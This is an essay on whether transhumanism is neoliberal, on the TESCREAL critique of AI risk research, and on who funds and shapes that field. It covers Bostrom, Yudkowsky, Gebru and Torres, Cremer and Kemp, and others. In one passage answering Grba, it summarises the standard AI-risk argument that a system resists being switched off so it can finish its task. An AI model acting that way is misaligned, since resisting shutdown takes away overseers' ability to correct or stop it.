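Many critics who call transhumanism neoliberal focus more on what enhancement would do in a competitive economy, whatever its advocates believe, than on what the Extropians read. Their argument has three steps.

The argument that transhumanism is neoliberal begins with individual choice. Transhumanists often defend "morphological freedom", the right of each person to modify their body or to refuse. In *The Politics and Ethics of Transhumanism*, Alexander Thomas (2024) observes that this lets them avoid saying which changes are improvements, since each person decides. It also makes each person responsible for the consequences of enhancing themselves or declining to.

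Competition also puts pressure on the choice. Suppose two junior lawyers are competing for one $50,000 bonus, and a drug that sharpens concentration costs $2,000 a year. If both take it or neither does, each has an even chance of the bonus. If only one takes it, that lawyer's chance rises to 70 per cent. The table shows what the first lawyer gains on average, after paying for any drug.

| First lawyer | Second lawyer abstains | Second lawyer takes the drug |
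|---|---|---|
| Abstains | $25,000 | $15,000 |
| Takes the drug | $33,000 | $23,000 |

Each lawyer gains $8,000 by taking the drug, whatever the other does. So both take it, though nobody forces them to, and each ends up $2,000 worse off than if neither had. The firm then notices that its lawyers are doing more work and raises the target for everyone. A colleague who met the old target can't take the drug because of a heart condition, so he misses the new one.

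Finally, people come to see a problem with the job as a problem with the worker. If its lawyers are exhausted, the firm could hire more, but it may prefer to offer them a discount on a stronger drug. Lockhart describes a general pattern in which enhancement becomes a consumer choice and the body becomes something to keep investing in. Some transhumanists encourage this way of thinking. Thomas quotes David Pearce, Bostrom's co-founder at the World Transhumanist Association, as saying that "only hi-tech solutions can ever eradicate suffering from the world".

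The middle step is sound when people compete for a fixed prize, as the lawyers do, but weaker when an enhancement is useful in itself. A drug that improved memory would help a retired woman learn Italian even if all her neighbours took it too, and lawyers who made fewer mistakes would serve their clients better. Cost and side effects also matter. Coffee is a mild enhancer common in offices, and few people feel oppressed by it. A work phone that brings messages at midnight is closer to what critics fear, because it began as a convenience and many employees can no longer refuse it.

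The pressure to enhance can also arise without a free market. Candidates for a state examination with few places would face the same calculation as the lawyers, and so would soldiers if armies competed to enhance them. Nobody involved has to be a transhumanist, because an employer can raise a target without knowing anything about transhumanism. Transhumanism might add a reason to see the result as progress, but Lockhart's article is theoretical and doesn't measure whether it has persuaded anyone to see it that way.

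Thomas makes a more careful version of the argument. He accepts that transhumanism has a left wing as well as a libertarian one, and he judges the movement by values that More and the transhumanist writer Natasha Vita-More claim for it: inclusivity, plurality and constant questioning of what people know. He argues that technology developed under "advanced capitalism" will undermine inclusivity through what he calls systemic dehumanisation, plurality through pressure to conform, and questioning through control over data.

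This criticism can apply even to a transhumanist who hates free markets, so it is harder to dismiss than pointing out that some of the movement's founders were libertarians. But a socialist transhumanist could accept all of it and conclude that capitalism must end. Thomas answers that transhumanists treat life as an engineering problem, a habit of mind he also finds in capitalism. Transhumanists do have this habit, but the movement's own forerunners show that it is not distinctively capitalist.

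### Transhumanists who were not free-marketeers

Bell and Taillandier begin their history in Britain after the First World War, with the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane and the crystallographer J. D. Bernal. Haldane's *Daedalus* (1924) predicted that biologists would take control of evolution and that embryos would grow outside the womb. Bernal, a Marxist, imagined in 1929 that people would replace most of their organs with machinery and join their brains into a shared mind. Both men thought that humanity had to abolish capitalism to reach such a future, and both saw the Soviet Union as a model of scientific organisation. Later transhumanists kept many of these hopes but combined them with different politics.

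| Writer | Main period | Economy | Government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haldane and Bernal | 1920s and 1930s | An end to capitalism | A world government guided by scientists |
| Julian Huxley | 1930s to 1950s | Liberal and anti-communist | Nations drawn together by bodies such as UNESCO |
| F. M. Esfandiary | 1970s | Automation that frees people from work | Direct democracy through computer networks |
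| Max More | 1990s | Free markets | Little or no state |
| Nick Bostrom | 2000s | Markets with subsidies and regulation | Cooperation between states |

Esfandiary, an Iranian-American futurist who later renamed himself FM-2030, is hard to place politically. He thought capitalists and socialists were equally stuck in the past. Libertarians admired his 1970 book *Optimism One*, but one of them complained that his next book was full of "outdated socialist economic views". Esfandiary also called it primitive to leave decisions about having children to individuals, a view that conflicts sharply with morphological freedom.

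Bostrom belonged to the Extropians' circle before he co-founded the World Transhumanist Association, which he did partly to make room for other political views. He wanted individuals to be free to enhance themselves, but he also wanted the state to subsidise beneficial enhancements and outlaw harmful ones. In 2003 he wrote that the libertarian approach was less appropriate for choices about reproduction.

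In an earlier study, *“Staring into the Singularity” and Other Posthuman Tales*, Taillandier (2021) examined mostly American writing since the 1960s about cryonics, nanotechnology and superintelligence. She found three different ideas of what would carry humanity into the posthuman future: the unlimited liberty of the individual, the market's ability to organise knowledge, and a rational adding-up of everyone's long-term interests. All three are broadly liberal, but they partly conflict, and only the market idea is plainly Hayek's. Someone who adds up long-term interests, for example, may well decide to tax or prohibit something that a free market would supply.

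The left's own programme is technoprogressivism, the position that technological change counts as progress only if people share its costs, risks and benefits fairly. Its fullest statement is James Hughes's book *Citizen Cyborg* (2004), which argues that governments should regulate enhancements for safety and make them available to everyone, including through public healthcare. Abou Farman's anthropology encyclopedia entry *Transhumanism* (2022) mentions other variants, including a proposed Black transhuman liberation theology and the transgender transhumanism of the inventor Martine Rothblatt. Some anarchists also call themselves transhumanists and oppose capitalism outright.

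Public provision would give the lawyers equal access to the drug without making it optional. If the state paid, neither lawyer would lose $2,000, and a poor lawyer could compete with a rich one. But each would still feel obliged to take the drug, and the colleague with the heart condition would be no better off. A legal limit on working hours would help him more than a free prescription. Technoprogressives can support both, and Hughes also defends a basic income, which would help because people who can afford to leave a job can also refuse its demands.

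It is hard to say how many transhumanists hold each of these views. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, a transhumanist himself, wrote that "the vast majority of Extropians are radical libertarians", but *The Extropian Creed* (Goertzel, 2000) gives only his impressions of the group and its mailing list, without a count. Bauwens was no more precise when he placed the World Transhumanist Association mostly on the centre-left in 2009. A good survey of members would show which of them was closer to the truth, but it would miss many of the people critics worry about. Ray Kurzweil, one of the most influential writers on the Singularity, rejects the transhumanist label, according to Thomas, and the US Transhumanist Party claimed only 880 members in 2019. Most members could be social democrats even if the people with the money to build the technology were not.

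### Premises, founders and money

Free-market politics doesn't follow from transhumanist premises. The belief that people should use technology to go beyond human limits doesn't settle who should pay for the technology, who should own it or who may forbid it. A right to enhance yourself could mean that nobody may stop you from buying a treatment, or that a health service must provide it. To reach More's conclusions, a transhumanist also has to believe that private exchange provides enhancements better than governments do. More brought that belief to transhumanism, and Goertzel reports that More had concentrated on economics from a libertarian perspective as a student at Oxford in the 1980s, before he founded anything.

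But the connection isn't purely accidental. The first Extropian principle calls for the removal of "political, cultural, biological, and psychological limits", which puts laws and ageing in the same category. People who resent one kind of limit may readily resent the other. Goertzel shared the Extropians' anger at governments that stopped people from experimenting on their own bodies. But when he suggested on the mailing list that compassion might be a universal value, he got what he called "Ayn Rand-ish refutations", and he left when his free month ended and he would have had to pay for a subscription.

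Bell and Taillandier's history supports a different criticism. They find that transhumanists of nearly every political persuasion would rather re-engineer human nature than design better institutions, and give scientific or economic elites a leading part in doing so. Haldane wrote that selective breeding might one day change character as quickly as politicians change institutions. Bernal expected an "aristocracy of scientific intelligence" to lead the way. The habit of treating social problems as bodily defects is therefore older than the market version of transhumanism, and it could be worse without a market. Haldane wanted eugenics to prevent the birth of the "inevitably inefficient one per cent of the population", and a person whom a government had put in that group could not switch to another provider, as a customer in a market could.

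Where the free-market version became dominant, it did so mostly for historical reasons. Hughes argued in *Technoprogressivism* (2009) that the left had grown suspicious of technology by the 1970s and abandoned it to neoliberals and market anarchists, who then found a natural home in Silicon Valley. This account suits Hughes, who wanted to win the left back, but it is consistent with Bell and Taillandier's finding that transhumanism's centre moved from Britain to the United States as its politics moved from socialism to liberalism. By Hughes's later account, the left lost its place on the World Transhumanist Association's board around 2009, and libertarians came to dominate the movement with help from the investor Peter Thiel. Farman, who has no stake in winning back the left, also describes the dominant tendency in Silicon Valley as individualist, hostile to government and pro-market.

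The political scientist Klaus-Gerd Giesen gives transhumanism a much larger role in his essay *Transhumanism as the dominant ideology of the fourth industrial revolution* (2022), which approaches the subject by studying power and how people justify and contest it. Klaus Schwab of the World Economic Forum popularised the term "fourth industrial revolution" for the merging of digital, physical and biological technologies. An ideology can justify such changes even if few people profess it, so transhumanism's small membership doesn't refute Giesen's claim. But whether transhumanism is "dominant" depends on how it compares with other justifications. Companies and governments also defend new technology by promising growth, jobs, cheaper products and an advantage over rival countries, and they can do so without mentioning posthumans.

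Recent politics has loosened the tie between transhumanism and free markets. In *Up/Down Politics and Techno-Human Relations* (2025), Thomas argues that transhumanist ideas now feed an authoritarian politics, which he calls "post-neoliberal", among technology billionaires who have aligned themselves with Donald Trump. One of its themes is exit, the wish to escape taxes and environmental damage with rockets and bunkers, which recalls Tom Bell's settlement at sea. In *Is Silicon Valley Afraid of Gender?*, Taillandier doubts that either authoritarianism or libertarian conservatism explains the billionaires' alliance with Trump, and uses transhumanism to show how the same challenge to the natural order can support both critical and conservative ideas about gender. If Thomas is right, these billionaires have kept their hopes for space colonies and superintelligence while moving closer to the state,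 as California's chip makers did when Japanese competition threatened them.

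## Does AI risk research inherit the politics of transhumanism?

Some of the best-known early writers on AI risk came out of the transhumanist groups of the 1990s. Critics have used this history to argue that AI risk research carries on the transhumanist project under a more respectable name. The people and institutions are easy to trace, but it is harder to say what this history implies about the research.

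### From the Extropians to Oxford

Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky were both active Extropians in the 1990s, according to Globaia, which published a digest of work by the critics Timnit Gebru and Émile P. Torres. Bostrom co-founded the World Transhumanist Association and later directed Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which shared offices with the Centre for Effective Altruism for years. Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and started the blog LessWrong in 2009. The rationalist community, whose members try to reason better by studying probability and common biases, grew up around the blog. Many of them concluded that AI mattered more than anything else they could work on.

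The Singularity Institute was optimistic at first. Gleiberman (2023), in *Effective Altruism*, quotes appeals from 2002 in which the institute told donors that the Singularity would do more good for their money than any other cause. Yudkowsky grew more anxious in the following years, and his aim shifted from bringing about a good Singularity to preventing a disastrous one.

Bostrom made the best-known argument for this change of emphasis in his 2003 paper "Astronomical Waste". He starts from total utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the most well-being, whoever enjoys it and whenever they live. If humanity could one day settle a large part of the universe, each second of delay would lose more than 10²⁹ possible lives. Bostrom concluded that preventing extinction matters more than settling space sooner, because extinction would lose the entire future and not just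 part of it.

Suppose the future could last a billion years, each equally valuable. A year's delay loses a billionth of the total value, while cutting the chance of extinction by one percentage point saves, on average, a hundredth of it. On these figures, a utilitarian should accept a delay of up to ten million years to reduce the risk by that much.

Effective altruists later built longtermism on this reasoning. The word dates from 2017, but Torres, who was a longtermist for many years, says people worked on existential risk in much the same spirit long before then.

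The idea of AI risk also has earlier sources. Grba (2025), in *Insidious Imaginaries*, traces the idea of runaway machine intelligence to the mathematician John von Neumann, who considered and rejected it in the 1940s. About two decades later, Jack Good described a machine that improves itself until it far surpasses people. This was some twenty years before the Extropians existed.

### Seven movements in one acronym

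Gebru, a computer scientist who studies bias in AI, and Torres, a philosopher, group seven movements under the acronym TESCREAL: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Singularitarians expect self-improving AI to transform history, and modern cosmists hope that our descendants will spread through the universe and re-engineer it. In Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, the transcript of a public conversation between the two, Torres says the acronym began as a convenience, because they had to list one movement after another whenever they mentioned someone like Bostrom.

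Their paper appeared in the journal *First Monday* in April 2024. Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, gives the four properties that they think make the movements one bundle:

- They share roots in transhumanism and many of the same members.
- They expect either a paradise or an apocalypse, as some religions do.
- They share discriminatory attitudes, including a fixation on IQ.
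- They have great influence in the technology industry, partly through billionaire donors.

Gebru and Torres trace the shared roots to eugenics. Francis Galton and other early eugenicists wanted to improve the population by influencing who had children. Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism", was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. Gebru and Torres treat modern transhumanism as a second wave of eugenics, whose advocates hope to improve people within a single generation and leave the choice to individuals.

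They argue that the old prejudices survived along with the old goal. In a 1996 email to the Extropian mailing list, Bostrom used a racial slur and asserted that white people were more intelligent than black people. He apologised in 2023, but Grba objects that he did not withdraw the claim about intelligence. Globaia's digest also describes a more recent case, in which the Centre for Effective Altruism tested a score for rating people. According to Carla Cremer, a former effective altruist, the score deducted points from people with an average IQ. It also gave low value to people working on poverty or climate change and the highest value to those working on AI.

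The score is more useful evidence than the email because an organisation can use a score to decide whom to court, though this one was only a trial. Neither example shows how common such attitudes are among AI risk researchers today. Gebru and Torres worked from the writings of leading figures, investigative journalism and histories of eugenics, which are good for finding links and striking cases but can't measure how widespread an attitude is.

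Gebru and Torres's argument about safety depends less on history. An engineer can test a bridge because somebody has specified the loads it must carry. Companies trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do nearly any intellectual task, have no such specification, so Gebru and Torres conclude that nobody can test the system properly. They also argue that presenting AGI as a safety problem lets these companies call themselves AI safety organisations while they release unsafe products, gather power and avoid answering for the harm they do. People who fear AI could accept most of this, since they fear a powerful system that nobody can test.

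In the Truthdig conversation, Gebru describes how alarm about AI has repeatedly led to new AI companies. DeepMind set out to build AGI with money from Elon Musk and Peter Thiel. After Google bought it, Musk and others became alarmed and founded OpenAI to develop AGI for everyone's benefit. Some of OpenAI's staff then decided the company wasn't careful enough and left to found Anthropic. Musk signed the March 2023 letter calling for a pause and launched xAI the same year.

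People who said they were worried about AI founded some of the companies now racing to build it. This history supports the claim about effects much better than the history of eugenics does. It doesn't show that their fears were insincere. Nor does it show that the race would not have happened without them, since Google was already working on AI when OpenAI began.

### How optimism became concern for safety

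In a paper she wrote as a doctoral student at the University of Antwerp, Mollie Gleiberman asks how transhumanism went from a fringe interest to a subject for governments. She calls effective altruism a "Trojan horse for transhumanism".

Her account begins with a 2002 strategy document in which James Hughes advised transhumanists to give up their "elitist anarcho-capitalist roots" and support government action to make new technologies safe, effective and fairly distributed. Gleiberman calls the result "transhumanitarianism", in which transhumanspirits present their aims as a way to save lives. One version promised direct benefits. The anti-ageing campaigner Aubrey de Grey, for example, argued that more than 100,000 people a day die of causes that almost never kill the young, so curing ageing would save more lives than anything else. The other version, which proved more persuasive, promised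 to prevent catastrophe.

Effective altruism then gave newcomers a path from ordinary charity to these aims. Someone who joins to buy malaria nets accepts that a child's life matters no less because she is far away. Longtermists extend the same principle from distance in space to distance in time. Gleiberman argues that leading effective altruists intended this progression, and that concern for poverty was mostly a way to lead people through it.

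She thinks talk of danger advances the technology in two ways. The first is inoculation, which means admitting a flaw in a project to protect the rest of it from criticism. The second is planning for a future, which makes that future seem settled. She compares AI risk to the "missile gap" of the Cold War, when American fears of a largely imaginary Soviet lead helped drive an arms race. In the same way, a research programme for making superintelligence safe may persuade governments that superintelligence is coming and that someone trustworthy should build it first.

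Gleiberman has good evidence that the goal stayed the same when the tone changed. In 2015 Bostrom said that it would be "a huge tragedy if machine intelligence were never developed". Three years later Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute wrote that never building AGI would be a tragedy comparable to AGI wiping us out. Her evidence that safety research builds the technology is more mixed. She points to Pieter Abbeel, who held posts at two organisations that received safety funding from effective altruists, and who also co-founded a company that makes robots to replace warehouse workers. His example shows that a researcher can do both kinds of work, but not that the safety money produced the robots.

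The claim about strategy has a bigger problem, which is that people who change their minds leave much the same published record as people who change their marketing. Hughes's document shows that one prominent transhumanist recommended a change of emphasis for tactical reasons, but Bostrom and Yudkowsky may have moved towards safety because they had become frightened. The charge of inoculation is also difficult to answer, because if both praise for AI and warnings about it count as promotion, hardly anything a transhumanist could say would count against the theory.

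A demand to stop AI development would count against the claim that AI risk research inherits the politics of transhumanism. Gleiberman wrote in April 2023 that effective altruists thought it wrong-headed to halt or ban work on superintelligence. But Yudkowsky now wants an indefinite pause in AI research, and in 2025 he and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They could still hope for superintelligence in some distant and safer century, as Bostrom's arithmetic would allow, but a campaign to close the AI laboratories does little to promote them.

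### Becker, Grba and the industry

The science journalist Adam Becker applies the argument to today's tech industry in *More Everything Forever* (2025). He attacks existential risk research, along with effective altruism and proposals to settle Mars, and writes of "the leaders of Silicon Valley and their kept futurists". He argues that humanity's biggest problems are mostly social and that more technology or intelligence is unlikely to solve them. He favors heavy regulation and much higher taxes on the rich.

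In *The penalty of Adams*, Milan Ćirković (2026) answers Becker at length and with considerable contempt. Ćirković, an astronomer in Belgrade, edited a book on global catastrophic risks with Bostrom in 2008. He argues that any future, including a socialist one, requires people to survive, so studying threats to survival can't belong to one ideology. He also objects to Becker's division between social and technical solutions. Following the novelist Ursula Le Guin, he defines technology as the way people deal with the material world, which would make many social solutions technological too.

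The first reply is right, but Becker could agree that survival matters and still think that the field studies the wrong threats. The second reply mostly redefines "technology". If a tax law counts as technology, Becker can still object to spending on rockets and computers instead of better laws.

Ćirković also accuses Becker of contradicting himself by calling superintelligent AI a fantasy while demanding rules to stop companies from building it. These positions would conflict if the rules' only purpose were to prevent superintelligence, but the rules could also prevent harm from failed attempts to build it. A company digging for a lost city under a town could damage the houses even if the city never existed. Becker's claim that superintelligent AI is a fantasy is harder to defend, because the advances that weaken Carrico's dismissal of powerful AI also weaken Becker's.

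Grba, an artist and scholar in Belgrade, is more specific about how the ideas help companies. He borrows the term "techno-utopian complex" from earlier critics within the field to describe the combination of transhumanism, total utilitarianism and strong longtermism. He argues that existential risk research makes the industry look scientifically serious and its leaders look like responsible visionaries. He points out that when engineers warn that their own product may be catastrophically unsafe, the public ought to question their competence and their employers' motives. Instead, the warning makes the engineers look conscientious, and the companies go on as before.

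This is a plausible account of how a warning can improve a company's reputation, though Grba doesn't measure whether this has happened. His case against the risk itself is weaker. He says there is no reason to think that software built for a fixed purpose would adopt domination as its ultimate aim, but the usual argument for the risk doesn't assume that it would. In that argument, a system resists being switched off so that it can finish its task.

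### The charge of conspiracy

Hughes rejects the TESCREAL label, even though he once urged transhumanists to break with their libertarian past. He wrote the essay *Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL* with Eli Sennesh, a researcher at Vanderbilt University. They share some of the criticism of Silicon Valley's elites but think the critics have built a conspiracy theory by linking ideas and institutions into one reactionary plot. They argue that each of the seven philosophies has a progressive wing, and that by ignoring it the critics discredit all serious thinking about the future just when people need it. In July 2025 they made their case again on Bungacast's *Are We Living in Fast Times?*, where they discussed what was wrong with the acronym and what an alternative to "bourgeois futurism" might look like.

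They call this alternative "left futurism", and it resembles the technoprogressivism Hughes has long defended. According to IEET's *The Technoprogressive Agenda After Fascism*, his institute has worked for a basic income and on rules for human genetic engineering, while trying to resist "millennialist fever dreams".

The word "conspiracy" is an unfair description of Gebru and Torres's main evidence. A conspiracy theory involves secret coordination, but the overlaps they describe, in mailing lists, founders and offices, are on the public record. Gebru says she and Torres chose a single acronym because the people in these movements "all go to the same conferences". Historians group painters or economists into schools in much the same way. Hughes and Sennesh have a better case about transhumanism's progressive wings. A history that includes Bostrom's email but leaves out twenty years of transhumanist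 arguments for a basic income misrepresents the movement's politics.

### People who want to stop AI and people who want to speed it up

In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, the essayist Ozy Brennan grants that the concept is useful for one purpose, which is naming the beliefs shared by people who disagree about AI. Yudkowsky wants AI research to stop, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks people who delay it have blood on their hands. Yet both believe that human minds aren't unique, that the future will soon become very strange, and that intelligences descended from humanity should spread across the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats. A medieval peasant would notice that both parties believe in elections and free criticism of rulers, and would need a name for what they shared.

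Brennan objects that Torres treats shared premises as shared beliefs. Effective altruists may worry about AI without wanting to become posthuman or settle another galaxy. Some work on preventing engineered pandemics and give a fifth of their salary for malaria nets. Brennan also notes that people who fear AI generally expect it to become dangerous well before 2100. Concern for the eight billion people alive today would be enough for them to think the danger is urgent, without counting trillions of unborn people.

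Torres recognises the split between "doomers", who think AGI will probably kill everyone, and "accelerationists", who think it probably won't. But *The TESCREAL Bundle*, from Gebru's research institute DAIR, quotes an article in which Torres says the visions of effective altruists and accelerationists are "more or less identical". Andreessen seemed happy to be grouped this way. Truthdig's *Eugenics in the Twenty-First Century* (2023) reports that his Twitter profile called him a "TESCREAList" for a while.

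The trouble is that a person's vision of the distant future says little about what they want governments to do now.

| Person | Hopes for a posthuman future? | Position on advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | Yes | Stop the research indefinitely |
| Andreessen | Yes | Speed it up |
| Ćirković | Yes | Mostly dismisses the fear that AI will exterminate us |
| Torres | No | A moratorium, perhaps a permanent one |

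Torres is closer to Yudkowsky on policy than either is to Andreessen. Ćirković defends both transhumanism and existential risk research, but considers much of the alarm about AI close to hysteria. He quotes the economist Robin Hanson's view that future AIs will be our descendants.

The acronym groups Andreessen and Yudkowsky together because they would like the same things to happen in a thousand years, but Andreessen's position would suit an investor in AI companies, while Yudkowsky's would ruin one. That difference matters most to incumbents, so overlooking it is a serious limitation in a critique concerned with who gains. The acronym works better as a history of ideas. It explains, for example, why two people who disagree so bitterly both take superintelligence for granted.

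### What ancestry can show

Most of the critics aren't careful enough when they infer the present function of AI risk research from its origins. Galton, whom Gebru and Torres place at the start of the eugenics tradition, also developed the statistical idea of correlation while studying heredity. A doctor who uses correlation to look for the side effects of a drug isn't practising eugenics. One would judge correlation's present function by how people use it now.

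An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, applies the critics' method to their own ideas. It argues that their talk of secular religion and millenarianism repeats theological debates from the first half of the twentieth century. If a dubious or forgotten ancestry were enough to discredit an idea, it would discredit the critics' ideas too.

Ancestry is still useful evidence. It affects how much weight agreement deserves, since ten researchers who reached a conclusion separately support it better than ten who all learned it from Bostrom's books or on LessWrong. It also suggests where to look for premises that people have stopped noticing, such as those in the definition of existential risk. Bostrom's 2002 paper defined existential risks to include both human extinction and a permanent failure to reach technological maturity or spread beyond Earth. As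 Grba points out, a fair and sustainable society that stayed on Earth with modest technology could therefore count as a catastrophe alongside nuclear war.

A person doesn't need to be a transhumanist to object to a machine that kills everybody. But opposition to a permanent ban on superintelligence often depends on transhumanism, because someone with no wish to live forever or settle other planets has little reason to regret never building it. The critics' claim of inheritance is therefore strongest when a risk researcher supports a pause but rules out a ban because humanity must eventually fulfil its "potential".

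The politics has changed more than the goals. Many Extropians wanted to abolish the state. In 2019 Bostrom described ways of dealing with very dangerous inventions, including a system in which everyone would wear cameras and microphones and "freedom officers" could send in drones or the police. Yudkowsky has supported a treaty that would permit military strikes on countries that defied a ban on AI. Neither idea has much to do with the market anarchism of the 1990s, so critics who call them authoritarian will find little support for the charge in what the Extropians read.

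If AI risk research has inherited any politics from transhumanism, it is more likely to be what Thomas calls "up wing" thought, a tradition of treating technology as a way out of political and ethical disputes and intelligence as the means of solving every other problem. Someone who expects a well-designed superintelligence to end poverty may see little point in arguing about wages. This habit is common among people who want to build safe AGI quickly. It is less evident among those who want to stop AGI development, because they need laws and treaties and have to persuade the public to support them.

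Many people who now warn about AI never belonged to any of these movements. Gebru says that the eminent machine learning researchers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton were not part of the bundle, and Torres recalls that longtermists once struggled to interest the two in superintelligence. Far more people signed the March 2023 letter than belonged to the US Transhumanist Party. This comparison is rough, since most signatories were not risk researchers and some were transhumanists, but the warning has clearly spread far beyond its original proponents.

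Gebru says that Bengio talked to Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute and was suddenly in "full-blown Doomer mode", and she suspects that scientists who convert are drawn to a secular religion that makes them feel important. She may be right about how Bengio first came to take AI risk seriously. But scientists often change their minds after talking to someone, and Bengio, who helped to invent modern machine learning, is well placed to judge what he hears about it. His conversion doesn't prove that the danger is real, but critics who want to show that he is wrong have to address his reasons, because he has no Extropian past for them to point to.

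## Who pays for AI risk research, and who controls it?

Bengio and Hinton had secure careers before they took up AI risk, but most people who work on it full time needed funding before they could start. Rich donors provided it in the early years, and governments and AI companies joined them later. The companies also own the most advanced systems, so even well-funded researchers need their cooperation to study those systems from the inside.

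### The donors

James Martin, an information technology entrepreneur who lived on a private island in Bermuda, funded the start of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. According to Ough's *The Anti-Catastrophe League*, Martin gave the university more than £70 million in 2005, its largest gift at the time. A small part went to Bostrom's institute, enough to fund a few people for three years. The institute worked mainly on the ethics of human enhancement, partly with EU money, and gave more time to AI only in the early 2010s, when machine learning began to advance. Elon Musk became a donor after praising Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*.

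The sums grew quickly after that.

| Funder | Date | Sum | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| James Martin | 2005 | Over £70 million | Research on the future at Oxford, with a small part for Bostrom's institute |
| Elon Musk | 2015 | $10 million | AI safety grants through the Future of Life Institute |
| FTX Future Fund | 2022 | Over $160 million | Longtermist causes, including AI safety |
| Open Philanthropy | Up to 2023 | About $336 million | AI safety |
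| British government | 2023 | £100 million | A taskforce that became the AI Security Institute |

Stephen McAleese estimated the Open Philanthropy figure in *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* (2023). Most of Open Philanthropy's money comes from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The organization renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. By then it had directed more than $4 billion across all its causes.

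Several of the main donors have owned part of an AI company. Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, invested in Anthropic in 2021. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX put about $500 million into Anthropic, roughly three times what its Future Fund gave away before FTX collapsed in November 2022. 杨 (2026) reports in *Anthropic承认限制直接加速AI开发的能力*, on the Chinese news site DoNews, that Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public. A successful sale could make far more money available for AI risk research and make more of that money depend on the success of one AI company.

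The donors haven't always acted as their apparent conflict of interest would predict. Tallinn helped found the Future of Life Institute and signed its March 2023 letter calling for a pause, though an investor who cared only about his shares would have kept quiet.

Open Philanthropy's closest tie to a laboratory was a $30 million grant to OpenAI in 2017, which gave Open Philanthropy's co-founder Holden Karnofsky a seat on OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy disclosed in the grant announcement that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, advised it and shared a house with Karnofsky, and that Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. The Amodeis later co-founded Anthropic, where Karnofsky took a job in 2025. Open Philanthropy was honest about these ties, but disclosing them did not make it independent of the company it was funding.

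All these sums are tiny beside what companies spend on building AI. At the rate Quiroz-Gutierrez gives for 2026, the five biggest companies by AI spending together spend $336 million in less than four hours. The comparison is crude, because philosophical research doesn't need data centres, but it makes it hard to believe that the industry depends on risk research for its growth. However, a small field is cheap to dominate, and a donor who could never influence Amazon's budget can easily become the main employer of people who study human extinction.

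The companies employ safety researchers too, though outsiders rarely learn how much they spend on them. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on how to control superintelligence. It dissolved the team the next year, and Jan Leike, one of the team's leaders, said on leaving that the team had struggled to get enough computing power. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI, planned in 2026 to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between safety and more capable models. 杨 reports that METR couldn't finish the check because Anthropic changed the scope partway through.

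Government money reduces the field's dependence on donors much more than its dependence on companies. The British institute can pay its own staff, but it needs a company's agreement to examine a model before release.

### Influence without orders

A funder can change a field without telling anybody what to conclude. Suppose 100 graduates want to study AI risk, half to learn how to make powerful systems safe and half to ask whether anybody should build them. A donor who finds the first question more promising funds sixteen from the first group and four from the second. The field now leans four to one toward the first question, although nobody has changed their mind. In ten years, those twenty people will be reviewing the next applicants.

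Careers and access to models can have a similar effect. The best-paid safety jobs are at the laboratories, so someone who hopes to get one has a reason to criticise the laboratories gently. In *strengthening safety with external testing*, OpenAI describes letting outside groups test early versions of its models since GPT-4. A group that needs early access for its next study has something to lose by embarrassing the company, even if nobody there would threaten it.

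These pressures don't all favour the same conclusion. Donors who fear AI will tend to fund people who share their fear, so the field may overestimate the danger. A company that employs safety researchers will tend to keep those who think it can manage the danger, so its researchers may underestimate the danger, or at least overestimate the company's ability to manage it. Critics who say that money corrupts AI risk research therefore need to specify whether they mean money from donors or from companies.

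### Cremer and Kemp

The most detailed complaint about the field's narrowness came from two of its own researchers, Carla Zoe Cremer, who had worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, and Luke Kemp, who was at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. In *Democratising Risk*, first posted in December 2021, Cremer and Kemp (2024) argue that the study of existential risk is dominated by a "techno-utopian approach" that combines transhumanism, total utilitarianism and strong longtermism. They describe it as an ideal type, so a writer can belong to the approach without holding every part of it. They find it in the field's most cited papers and in nearly all its popular books.

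They object mainly that few people share these beliefs. In one survey, 23.6 per cent of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of views that includes utilitarianism. A 2007 survey of 760 members of the World Transhumanist Association found that 90 per cent were men and that the median age was in the early thirties. Cremer and Kemp add that most of the field works in Oxford, Cambridge or the San Francisco Bay Area, and that the millionaires and billionaires who fund it often also advise it. Following the political theorist Hélène Landemore, they define an elite as a group with decision-making power that a random draw from the population would be unlikely to produce.

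The surveys support the claim only indirectly. Philosophers don't represent the public, and a 2007 poll of transhumanists can't show what AI risk researchers believe today. Cremer and Kemp acknowledge that better surveys are needed and that an unpopular moral theory may still be true. They argue that relying on a single theory is dangerous when nobody knows which is right.

That danger is clearest in what they call response risk, the chance that the field will recommend something harmful. Bostrom counts permanent stagnation as a catastrophe. An adviser who agrees may reject a lasting ban on superintelligence even if most citizens would happily live with it, and those citizens might never learn that the advice rested on a moral premise they didn't share.

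Cremer and Kemp also think the field's methods lag behind those of disaster research. An earthquake researcher asks how strong the shaking will be, but also who lives in badly built houses and whether the hospitals will still have power. They say existential risk researchers focus too much on studying threats separately and on multiplying tiny probabilities by vast numbers of future people.

They propose studying how humanity might die out separately from how bad that would be. They also want researchers to state their moral assumptions, use a wider range of methods and let more people decide which risks are worth taking, through public deliberation as well as surveys. For example, a few hundred people chosen by lot might hear from engineers, philosophers and trade unionists before advising on a limit to AI development. In *Democratising Risk - or how EA deals with critics*, an Effective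 Altruism Forum post that accompanied the 2021 version, Cremer also called for breaking up the large funders, protecting whistleblowers, making funding decisions transparent and giving ordinary members a say in who gets grants.

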